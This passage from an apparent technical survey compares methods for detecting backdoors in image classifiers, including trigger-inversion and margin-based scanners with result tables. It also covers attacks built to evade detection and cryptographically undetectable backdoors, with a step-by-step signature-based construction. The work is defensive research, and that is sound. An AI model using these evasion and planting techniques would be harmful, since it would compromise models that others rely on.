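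Researchers have not agreed on the best layer to check. Chen and colleagues got better results on handwritten digits from the last hidden layer alone, while Tran and colleagues removed more poisoned images with the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers just before the end of their network, than with any other layer they tested. Both tested fixed triggers. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of layer made little difference after they applied UMAP. For an unknown sample-specific trigger, it seems safer to check several depths, but each extra check adds false alarms. Checking five layers, each with a 1% false-positive rate, could flag up to 5% of clean samples if an alarm at one layer is enough to flag a sample.

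Defenders should fix thresholds before looking at the suspect data, because small changes can greatly affect the false alarm rate. Hou and colleagues used a stability threshold of 0.02 for FLARE. Raising it to 0.05 left false alarms near zero for ISSBA but increased them to 41% for an all-to-all attack with a fixed patch.

A few warning signs apply to almost any published result:

- The target class is mostly poisoned, so a detector that flags the smaller group may remove the clean samples.
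- There is no test on a clean dataset. FLARE wrongly flagged only 0.01% of a clean CIFAR-10 training set but 2.9% of clean Tiny-ImageNet, which is about 2,900 images.
- All the poisoned samples come from one source class. This favours methods that look for one direction or one extra group.
- The paper gives only an AUROC, or a precision from a test set where half the inputs are triggered.
- The clean reference data comes from a different source than the inputs the detector will face. New cameras or lighting can cause false alarms, and a guarantee like CBD's no longer holds.
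- The model's accuracy on clean images is unusually low. In Hou and colleagues' clean-label test, a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 would cover every image in the target class. Clean accuracy was 84%, compared with 94% for a clean model, about what one would expect if the model no longer recognised ordinary images of that class. FLARE caught 100% of the poisoned samples, but removing them would leave no training images for the class.

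## Scanning a trained model one class at a time

A defender who has only the trained model can't cluster poisoned samples, but can still probe the model one class at a time. Most scanners solve one optimisation problem per class, reduce the result to a number, and flag the model if one class's number is far from the rest. Early scanners searched for a patch of pixels. Later ones search for a change in latent space, and some don't search for a trigger at all.

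### The smallest patch for each class

Neural Cleanse, the standard example of trigger inversion, searches for a patch. A mask m gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and a pattern p gives the replacement colours. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. For a candidate target class t, the search minimises

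sum over clean images x of L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The loss L is small when the model f assigns x′ to class t, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's weights, and λ sets how much the mask's size counts. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the images. The score for class t is the size of the final mask.

An outlier test then compares the classes. It uses the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

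anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 72, 75, 76, 79, 81, 84, 85, 86 and 90. The median is 80 and the MAD is 5. The class at 20 has an index of 60 / 7.41 = 8.1, so the test flags it. The class at 72 has an index of 8 / 7.41 = 1.1 and passes. With this median and MAD, the test flags only classes whose masks are smaller than about 65.

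The threshold is 2 regardless of the number of classes. If clean classes follow a bell curve, each has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold on the small side, so about 21% of clean ten-class models and about 60% of clean 40-class models would raise an alarm. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports false-positive rates of 28% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on a 40-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet.

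A fixed trigger tends to produce a small mask, like the one of size 20, because the best mask can be no larger than the trigger. The input-aware attack removes this limit because each trigger works only on its own image. None of the attacker's patterns will convert a mixed set of images, so the search has to find another patch that does. That patch could be a piece of the target class, such as a cat's face large enough to make the model classify a truck as a cat. Clean classes need the same kind of patch, so the target class can easily end up with a mask of size 72.

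In the original Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues described a backdoor trigger as causing arbitrary images to be misclassified, and an adversarial perturbation as made for one image and ineffective on others. By that distinction, the input-aware attack's patterns are closer to adversarial perturbations than to triggers.

### Fixed triggers left behind by varying ones

A model trained on varying triggers may still respond to a fixed one, as ISSBA's face experiment suggested, and *DeBackdoor* relies on this. Its defender has a small set of clean images and can access the model only by submitting inputs and reading the output probabilities.

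The defender chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters or warps, and searches it for each target class using simulated annealing. Each search starts with a random trigger from the family and makes small random changes to it. It keeps changes that help and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally accepts one that hurts, though less often as the search goes on.

The ASR is a poor guide for this search because a slightly better trigger may not change any predictions. The method therefore uses a smoothed version. If δ(x) is the target's probability on the altered image minus the highest probability of any other class, the score is the average of

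1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x))).

This rises gradually as the target class becomes more likely relative to the other classes. The scan judges each class by its own score, without comparing classes. That matters for all-to-all attacks, where many classes have small triggers and none is an outlier. For those attacks, the search uses images from one source class at a time.

The AUROC was 1.00 for both WaNet and LIRA, the attack that generates faint noise for each image, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST (handwritten digits). This held for the single-target and all-to-all versions of both attacks. The researchers trained 1,700 clean and backdoored models for these two attacks and two others.

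The WaNet result depends on searching the same kind of warps that WaNet uses, which a defender facing an unfamiliar attack couldn't do. The LIRA result is more relevant because a fixed noise pattern was enough to detect the attack even though the attacker's noise varies. However, single-target LIRA models on CIFAR-10 scored 75% on average, compared with 16% for clean models, so the 95% threshold used for WaNet would miss at least a fifth of the LIRA models. A perfect AUROC means some threshold separates backdoored models from clean ones, but a defender with a single suspect model has to choose the threshold in advance.

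Clean models can also have classes that are easy to reach. On MNIST, the AUROC for patch attacks fell to 0.9, and all of the method's target-class errors were predictions of the digit 8. A patch of up to 10 × 10 pixels can turn many other digits into something like an 8.

### FeatureRE and a region of feature space

If the triggers share few pixel patterns, a scanner can search for what they share inside the network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, the scanner that detected WaNet and the input-aware attack in the LOTUS comparison.

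FeatureRE splits the network at the last convolutional layer. Let h(x) be the latent representation there and B the rest of the network. The search adjusts two things together: an input transformation F, which is a small image-generating network, and a mask m over the latent features. For a candidate class t, it minimises

average over clean images x of L(B((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ q), t),

where q is the average of m ⊙ h(F(x)) over the clean images. So the search takes the masked features that the transformed images have on average, pastes them into the representations of ordinary images, and checks whether the network then predicts t. There are three constraints:

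- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, so the transformation changes each image only slightly.
- The standard deviation of m ⊙ h(F(x)) across images is at most τ₂, so the transformed images nearly agree on the masked features.
- ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃, so the mask covers only a small part of the latent features, 5% by default.

The second constraint defines the region that triggered inputs should fall into, where the masked features are close to q and all other features can vary freely with the content of the image. Since F is a network, it can change each image differently, unlike a single patch.

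FeatureRE flags a class if pasting q into the clean representations makes the model assign more than 80% of them to that class. Like DeBackdoor, it doesn't need the target class to be an outlier. The test uses 10 clean images per class, and its accuracy fell noticeably with fewer.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
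| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WaNet | MNIST | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Three older scanners (ABS, DeepInspect and K-Arm) each caught between two and four of the 20 input-aware models. The difference is large even with so few models. The ISSBA result is much less certain, because catching 4 of 5 models is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

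In the input-aware tests, FeatureRE classified 85% of models correctly when it split the network at the 9th, 11th or 13th convolutional layer, 90% at the 15th and 95% at the last. The higher accuracy at later layers fits the finding by Ahlers and colleagues that input-aware shifts converge late in the network.

Splitting the model late has a drawback, because clean classes also have features near the output that favour them. FeatureRE checks only that the pasted features lead to class t, not that the transformed images do, so it relies on the limits on F and m to avoid flagging everything. When Wang and colleagues relaxed τ₁ from 0.15 to 0.35, the scanner caught all 20 input-aware models but also flagged 3 of the 20 clean ones.

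### CEPA and a common latent change

CEPA searches for a common latent shift more directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give each clean image x its own input change δ_x and look for a single latent change μ that all of them produce. For source class s and target class t, the search minimises

average over x in s of [ −log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ‖h(x + δ_x) − h(x) − μ‖² ],

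where p_t is the model's probability for the target class and h is now the representation at whichever hidden layer the defender picks. The first term pushes every image towards t. The second penalises latent shifts that differ from μ. If the attacker uses all the other classes as sources, the average runs over images from all of them.

The search alternates between improving each δ_x by gradient descent and setting μ to the average latent shift, which is the best choice for the current δ_x. The input changes start at zero, and the search is meant to stop soon after about 90% of the images reach the target. This keeps the changes small without an explicit limit.

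Each class then has two statistics. One is the size of the common change, ‖μ‖, which should be unusually large for the target class. The other is σ/‖μ‖, where σ² is the average squared distance of the individual shifts from μ. This should be unusually small. It carries the same information as the alignment ratio A used earlier for known triggers:

A = 1 / (1 + (σ/‖μ‖)²).

The ratio σ/‖μ‖ is 0.38 for the set of three shifts with A = 0.87 and 1.41 for the set with A = 0.33. CEPA estimates this agreement without the trigger, by constructing input changes that agree as much as possible.

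For a clean class, the search can still find a δ_x for every image, but these are ordinary adversarial changes. Li and colleagues argue that nothing makes such changes produce the same latent shift across different images, so σ should stay high despite the penalty. They also expect ‖μ‖ to be small, because the model hasn't learned to respond strongly to any one trigger for that class. In their tests, the two latent statistics identified the target class for at least one layer, but the similarity of the input changes did not identify it.

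This separation should weaken near the output, where every successful adversarial example needs some push towards the target, so the researchers warn against using layers that are too late. On a 100-class model with a fixed patch, the anomaly index for ‖μ‖ was 28.4 at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 10.

The CIFAR-10 tests used one model per attack. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class for each backdoored model and of the most suspicious class for the clean model.

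| Layer and statistic | BadNets | WaNet | Chessboard pattern | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, ‖μ‖ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, σ/‖μ‖ | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, ‖μ‖ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, σ/‖μ‖ | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

CEPA detected WaNet at both layers with both statistics. But Li and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any statistic at any layer reaches 2, and under that rule the clean model is a false positive. One clean model is too few to estimate the false-positive rate. The WaNet model was also an easy case, because 900 poisoned images from each of nine classes made up about 62% of the target class.

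CEPA seems well suited to sample-specific triggers in principle, but the tests did not include ISSBA or the input-aware attack. The input-aware attack could be difficult for CEPA to detect because the attack's shifts converge in late layers, where CEPA is least able to distinguish a backdoor from adversarial examples.

### Maximum margins

MM-BD skips the trigger altogether. For each class t, it searches for any input z, however meaningless as a picture, that maximises the margin

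g_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(z),

where g_k is the model's score for class k before it converts scores to probabilities. MM-BD flags the model if one class can reach a far larger margin than the rest. It assumes that training makes the model respond too strongly to the trigger, whatever form the trigger takes. Because z doesn't start from a real image, the method needs no clean data, and a trigger that varies from image to image breaks no assumption of the search.

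Like other class-by-class scores, the margin also reflects a class's natural features, so a distinctive clean class can cause a false alarm or hide the real target.

### Removing a class's own features

Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), published in December 2025, is an addition to existing scanners that tries to remove that natural contribution.

A linear classifier shows the idea. Suppose class k has weight vector w_k, and a scanner looks for the input of length 1 with the highest score w_k · z. The best score is simply the length of w_k. Take three classes:

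| Class | Weight vector | Highest score | Highest score without the class's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, distinctive | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Clean, ordinary | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Backdoor target | (0, 3, 2) | 3.6 | 2 |

In the target class, natural features contribute 3 and the trigger contributes 2. The distinctive clean class scores highest in the ordinary comparison. If z must be at right angles to the clean samples of the class under test, both clean classes drop to zero and the target class drops to 2, the trigger's contribution.

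The derivation in the CSO paper assumes that the weights of a clean class are a combination of that class's own training samples. In the usual multi-class perceptron, samples from other classes also contribute, with negative weights, so a clean class wouldn't drop exactly to zero. A strict right-angle condition would also be unworkable in many networks, because five thousand samples can easily span all 512 dimensions and leave no direction to search.

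The practical version uses a penalty instead. From about 10 clean images of each class, CSO learns a mask v_t over the features of the last convolutional layer. It picks the mask so that the features it keeps are enough to recognise the class and the features it discards are not. The penalty is

C_t(z) = average over clean images x of class t of max(0, cos(h(z), v_t ⊙ h(x))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. MM-BD with CSO maximises the margin minus λC_t(z), and the margin it reaches is still the score for the class. The same penalty can go into the Neural Cleanse objective, where it discourages patches that look like pieces of the target class.

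*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tests this on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per setting, with five runs on each model. A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target class. In the next table, all triggers work on every source class. The poisoning rate is 1% for BppAttack and 5% for both WaNet and the input-aware attack. The Tiny-ImageNet rows use 40 classes.

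| Dataset | Scanner | Clean models flagged | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 28% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse + CSO | 30% | 54% | 74% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD | 14% | 90% | 76% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BD + CSO | 4% | 88% | 84% | 36% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 38% | 72% | 10% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse + CSO | 26% | 78% | 10% | 100% |
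| GTSRB | MM-BD | 24% | 88% | 24% | 100% |
| GTSRB | MM-BD + CSO | 14% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Neural Cleanse | 90% | 38% | 0% | 30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Neural Cleanse + CSO | 72% | 36% | 12% | 44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MM-BD | 22% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MM-BD + CSO | 12% | 100% | 28% | 100% |

MM-BD with CSO has the fewest false positives on all three datasets. It reliably detects WaNet backdoors, but it misses most input-aware backdoors on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. Small differences in the table are weak evidence because each percentage comes from only ten different models.

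The researchers chose about the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an ASR near 90%. When they raised the rate to 10% on CIFAR-10, MM-BD with CSO detected 96% of WaNet backdoors, 96% of input-aware ones and 88% of BppAttack ones. A more heavily poisoned model presumably responds more strongly to the trigger, so published detection rates likely overstate how often a detector would catch an attacker who poisons as little data as possible.

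Limiting the trigger to one source class hurt detection much more. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO fell to 20% for WaNet and 48% for the input-aware attack, and stayed at 36% for BppAttack.

### Triggers that resemble the target class

CSO works best when the trigger's features are distinct from the target class's own. The researchers checked this by measuring the average cosine similarity between various images and clean target-class images on the target's masked features. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at the last convolutional layer.

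| Attack | Clean source images | Triggered source images | Other clean target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| BppAttack | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Adding a BadNets patch, a single altered pixel or a WaNet warp doesn't make an image more like the target class in these features. The model predicts the target for some other reason, which CSO tries to isolate. By contrast, the input-aware trigger closes about two-thirds of the gap between source and target images, and the BppAttack trigger closes about four-fifths.

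For most attacks, triggered images overlap less with the target class in deep layers than in early ones. But for the input-aware attack, the overlap rises from 0.23 at the 5th layer to 0.58 at the 17th, and for BppAttack it rises from 0.17 to 0.63. For WaNet, it rises to 0.53 at the 13th layer, then falls to 0.33.

For these two attacks, the penalty probably removes part of the trigger's contribution along with the natural features. That may explain some of the missed detections, but it can't explain all of them, because CSO still improved on plain MM-BD in most of the tests. The network type doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since WaNet used the same PreActResNet-18 and looked more like BadNets at the last layer.

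BppAttack's high overlap is compatible with the clear separation that Tajalli and colleagues measured for it, because two groups can point in similar directions on selected features and still be separable using the full representation. A scanner without any triggered samples can't compare the two groups on the full representation.

### BARBIE and competition between classes

BARBIE compares the classes' latent representations by mixing them. Take one representation v_b that the model assigns to class b and another v_k that it assigns to class k. The relative competition score (RCS) is the smallest share β of v_k for which the mixture

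(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

gets the label k. If the rest of the network were linear, with b ahead by 6 points in v_b and k ahead by 2 in v_k, the labels would switch at β = 0.75. A high score means that v_b has a strong hold on the output.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this with real triggered samples. With a fixed patch, the backdoor's target class had an average score of 0.65, compared with the two averages they give for a benign model, 0.52 and 0.44. With the input-aware attack, the target class averaged only 0.17. They explain that a fixed trigger dominates almost any representation mixed with it, whereas an input-aware trigger loses its effect once other content disturbs it. A scanner that looked only for unusually strong classes would therefore miss the input-aware attack, so BARBIE also checks for unusually weak ones.

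The actual method needs no images. It works as follows:

1. Split the network near the middle. For each class, find a latent representation that the second half assigns to that class as confidently as possible.
2. Find another for each class that also pushes down the scores of all the other classes. This is meant to bring out the trigger's part of the target class.
3. Calculate the RCS for each ordered pair of classes, mixing a representation from step 2 with one from step 1.
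4. Summarise the scores in a range of indicators, such as each class's average and the spread and skew of the whole set.
5. Compare the indicators with their normal ranges in models known to be clean, after widening the ranges to reduce false alarms.

The tests used 200 backdoored models per attack and 200 benign models per dataset, far more than in the other white-box studies here. The table gives the results for the single-target input-aware attack.

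| Dataset | BARBIE: caught | BARBIE: clean models flagged | Neural Cleanse: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 2.3% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes | 100% | 3.6% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |

BARBIE also caught every all-to-all version on these datasets. With a single target class, it caught 100% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on Tiny-ImageNet, with false-positive rates just over 5%. Neural Cleanse does worse on CIFAR-10 here than in the CSO tests partly because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to keep false positives below 5%, whereas its false-positive rate in the CSO tests was 28%.

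These are the best results for the input-aware attack, but they depend on clean reference models. BARBIE used 30% of the benign models, about 60 per dataset, to set the normal ranges, and these had the same architecture and training data as the suspect models. The scan needs no images, but someone has to train the reference models or obtain them from a trusted source. Zhang and colleagues suggest that model-sharing platforms could do this.

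Reference models trained on a different dataset worked less well overall. When clean models trained on pictures of clothing set the ranges for CIFAR-10, BARBIE still caught 99.7% of single-target input-aware backdoors, with 5.7% false positives, but its average detection rate over all twelve kinds of attack fell to 79%. How much step 5 widens the ranges also matters. Without any widening, false positives were between 16% and 22%. The researchers chose a different setting for each dataset, so a defender with a new dataset would have to find a suitable one without knowing which models are backdoored.

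The main tests included only one sample-specific attack, the input-aware attack, so BARBIE's near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well it would detect ISSBA or BppAttack.

### Choosing a scanner

| Method | What has to be true of the backdoor | What the defender needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One patch works on most images and is much smaller than for other classes | The model and a small clean set | One search per class |
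| DeBackdoor | A trigger from a family the defender tries works on most images | Query access and a small clean set | Many queries per class and trigger family |
| FeatureRE | Triggered images agree on a few late features | The model and 10 clean images per class | A generator network trained for each class or pair |
| CEPA | Triggered images share a large latent shift | The model and 2 to 10 clean images per class in the tests | About 2 hours for 10 classes and 40 hours for 100 |
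| MM-BD | The target class can reach an unusual margin | The model only | One search per class |
| MM-BD + CSO | The margin stays high without the class's natural features | The model and about 10 clean images per class | Slightly more than MM-BD |
| BARBIE | One class has an unusually strong or weak hold, or the overall pattern is unusual | The model and clean reference models | About 2 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 93 for GTSRB, plus the reference models |

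MM-BD with CSO is a sensible first scan for someone who has a single downloaded model and a few clean images per class. It takes little compute and has fairly few false positives, but passing it is weak evidence that a model has no input-aware trigger, especially if the model has many classes. FeatureRE is a good second check for those triggers and the only scanner here tested directly on ISSBA, though that test was small. Running both and acting on a flag from either could mean false alarms on up to 9% of clean CIFAR-10 models, based on their separate false-positive rates.

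BARBIE makes more sense for an organisation that screens many models of the same type and can reuse the reference models. DeBackdoor is the realistic option when the supplier only gives access through an interface, provided the defender can guess the trigger family. Neural Cleanse remains useful for fixed patches, partly because it produces a candidate trigger that a person can inspect. CEPA is harder to recommend until someone tests it on more models, and on CIFAR-10 it took about six times as long as training the classifier.

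Triggers that work on only one source class increase the computation needed by any scanner that has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. There are 90 ordered pairs with ten classes, 1,806 with GTSRB's 43 classes, and 39,800 with 200 classes.

As with live inputs, most alarms are false if backdoors are rare. If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of them and flags 4% of clean models, only about 19% of its alarms are real. With trigger inversion, the defender can check an alarm by applying the recovered change to new images and counting how many the model assigns to the suspected class. A high success rate shows that the model has a weakness worth fixing, though not necessarily that someone planted it.

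## Testing a detector where poisoned samples blend into their class

Triggered inputs can share a latent shift and still be hard to separate from clean samples of the target class, so a serious test of a detector has to include attacks designed to blend in.

### Why a shared shift can leave nothing to find

Suppose trucks centre on (0, 0) in a two-dimensional latent space, cats centre on (8, 0), and both classes have variance 1 in every direction. If the trigger adds (8, 4) to every truck, the poisoned samples centre 4 units from the cats' centre, and a detector that measures position along the second axis has an AUROC of 0.998. If the trigger adds (8, 1), the shift is still identical for every truck, but most of it moves the trucks to where the cats already are. The gap between the centres is then only 1 unit, and the best possible AUROC is 0.76.

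The gap may also point in different directions for different samples, as in the earlier ten-axis example, or there may be too few poisoned samples to affect the statistics of the class. A standard result on random matrices gives a limit for methods like spectral signatures. In a class with n samples, p latent dimensions and variance 1 in every direction, placing a share ε of the samples at a distance Δ from the rest along one axis adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance there. Unless this addition exceeds about √(p/n), the main direction of variation is essentially noise.

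For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 honest images in the target class, the smallest useful gaps are:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Gap needed, 64 dimensions (ResNet-20) | Gap needed, 512 dimensions (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.3% | 150 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Splitting the poisoned images into four equal groups along four different axes roughly doubles the gaps needed at rates of 1% and below. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures requires a much larger gap, about 14 at a 0.3% rate. At gaps in between, the method may or may not work. Detectors that score samples one at a time against clean data, such as Beatrix, don't depend on this limit.

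### The 2022 counterexamples

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, first checked whether existing attacks leave a gap between clean and poisoned samples. For each of six published attacks, they poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images, a 0.3% rate, and trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Two of the attacks, ISSBA and the input-aware attack, were sample-specific. The others were BadNets, Blend, a clean-label attack, and TaCT, an attack by Tang and colleagues that works on only one source class. Plots of the target class showed separate groups of clean and poisoned samples for all six attacks, and for three more, including WaNet, at a 2% rate.

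Qi and colleagues then built two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, to suppress this separation. Tajalli and colleagues later measured the latent traces of these attacks. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that four detectors removed. SPECTRE, published in 2021, is related to spectral signatures but uses robust statistics, so poisoned samples distort its estimate of the clean data less.

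| Attack | ASR | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
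| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples for every existing attack tested, but almost none for the two new ones. Models retrained on the filtered data still had an attack success rate of 69.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch. Spectral signatures did only slightly better than removing the same number of images at random, which would have caught about 4.4% of the poisoned ones.

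A low poisoning rate doesn't explain this by itself. Ordinary Blend with only 50 poisoned images still lost 84% of them to SPECTRE.

In the table, SPECTRE performs well against the two sample-specific attacks, while activation clustering performs poorly. Each figure is an average over three runs, so values near 33% or 67% probably mean that a detector succeeded in one or two runs and failed in the rest. The input-aware attack may have been easier to detect than the original. Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who only poisons data, and they list 150 poisoned samples for this attack without the correctly labelled counterexamples that tie each pattern to its own image.

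The first finding was also weaker on other data. On GTSRB at a 0.3% rate, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples for the input-aware, TaCT or Blend attacks. It removes samples only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it may just have picked the wrong class. Spectral signatures removed 96.2% of the input-aware samples on GTSRB, but also discarded 17.8% of the clean images.

Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean samples in the two counterexamples when they used the true labels to find the best linear boundary between the groups. The two attacks also aren't sample-specific in the ISSBA sense, because each puts the same trigger on every image at test time. These attacks show that latent separation isn't inevitable, but they don't show how well an attacker could make poisoned samples blend in while also varying the trigger from image to image.

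An attacker who controls training can evade detection even better. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) reports a backdoor that kept an attack success rate of 97.3% after spectral signatures and 96.2% after activation clustering, compared with 1.5% and 1.9% for an ordinary backdoor.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, analysed optimal sample-specific triggers and concluded that these triggers place inputs where clean data are sparse, which is almost the opposite of blending into the target class. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports a related result for linear models, where the most effective trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least. SCAn and CBD measure distance relative to normal variation, so they should detect a shift in that direction more easily. An attacker may therefore have to choose between the most effective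 trigger and the one that is hardest to detect.

That is only a conjecture for deep networks. The DSA analysis concerns the density of the images themselves, which may differ from density in a hidden layer. The DSA detection tests used Neural Cleanse, STRIP and saliency maps, none of which compares latent representations within a class.

### What still works, and what evasion costs

Some defences that don't rely on latent clusters worked better against the 2022 attacks. When Qi and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger and train the model to ignore it, the ASR of Adap-Patch fell to 2.2%, though that of Adap-Blend stayed at 72.4%. STRIP, set to reject 10% of clean inputs, detected 99.9% of inputs with the Adap-Patch trigger but only 7.4% of those with the Adap-Blend trigger. The attacker could evade STRIP by using a weaker trigger at test time, but this made the attack less successful.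 The version that STRIP detected only 5.3% of the time had an ASR of 25.6%.

Later repair methods work well against Adap-Blend. Wang and colleagues tested feature shift tuning (FST), a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, it cut Adap-Blend's ASR from over 90% to between 0.2% and 3.6%, depending on the poisoning rate. SampDetox, from 2024, cut it to 3.5%. On GTSRB, FST reduced the ASR to almost zero, while two simpler kinds of fine-tuning left it between 47% and 71%. FST was much less effective against the DSA attack, which still worked on 60% to 88% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

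These results measure backdoor removal. A method can remove a backdoor without identifying any poisoned samples, so a low ASR after repair is no evidence that a class-level detector would have detected the attack. The scores given earlier for newer detectors (FLARE, BARBIE and Class Subspace Orthogonalization) don't show this either, because they come from other attacks. FLARE's tests at different poisoning rates also went no lower than 2%, nearly seven times the rate in the table above. Anyone relying on one of these detectors would need its scores on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%.

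The evasive attacks succeeded less often than ordinary ones and altered more training images. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 60.8% and 93.1%. Adap-Patch's ASR dropped little on CIFAR-10 but reached only 63.1% on GTSRB. Adap-Blend altered 300 training images and Adap-Patch altered 450, while ordinary attacks needed 150.

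Concealing the poisoned samples better made the attack less effective. With the weakest concealment, Adap-Blend had an ASR of 89.0%, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned samples. With the strongest, SPECTRE removed none, but the ASR fell to 56.5%. The attacker can't simply make up the loss by adding more poisoned data, because both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000.

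A 56% success rate is enough for an attacker who can submit the same malicious file repeatedly, because only one attempt has to succeed. An attacker who has one chance to get through a face scanner needs a reliable trigger.

### Backdoors that cryptography protects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a much stronger sense than evading four detectors. In the paper's scenario, a company pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The firm returns a working model but keeps a secret key that lets it change how the model classifies any input by altering that input slightly.

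Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it, but forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant bits z, such as the last digits of a loan amount.
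2. Alongside the original classifier, the attacker adds a component that checks whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If it is not, the original classifier's answer stands. If it is, the added component replaces the answer with the attacker's.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker computes the signature of m and writes it into z.

Each message needs its own signature, so this trigger is about as sample-specific as possible. Copying the signature from one input to another doesn't activate the backdoor. Even a defender who has collected many triggered inputs can't use them to make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

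A model is undetectable to someone with query access, who can submit inputs and read the outputs, if no efficient algorithm can tell it from the original model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof relies on a basic assumption of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. As a rough illustration, suppose only one of 2¹²⁸ possible values of z is valid for a given message. A defender who had tried a billion random values every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding it.

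A defender who can read the network's weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. But the defender might notice the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Having some triggered inputs would make detection easier, though they are hard to get. Their signatures all differ, but each one makes the component output "valid", which is a clear example of a shared latent feature.

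Their second construction applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker trains the network honestly but tampers with the random numbers that define those features. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from one whose random numbers were not tampered with, even given the weights and the training data.

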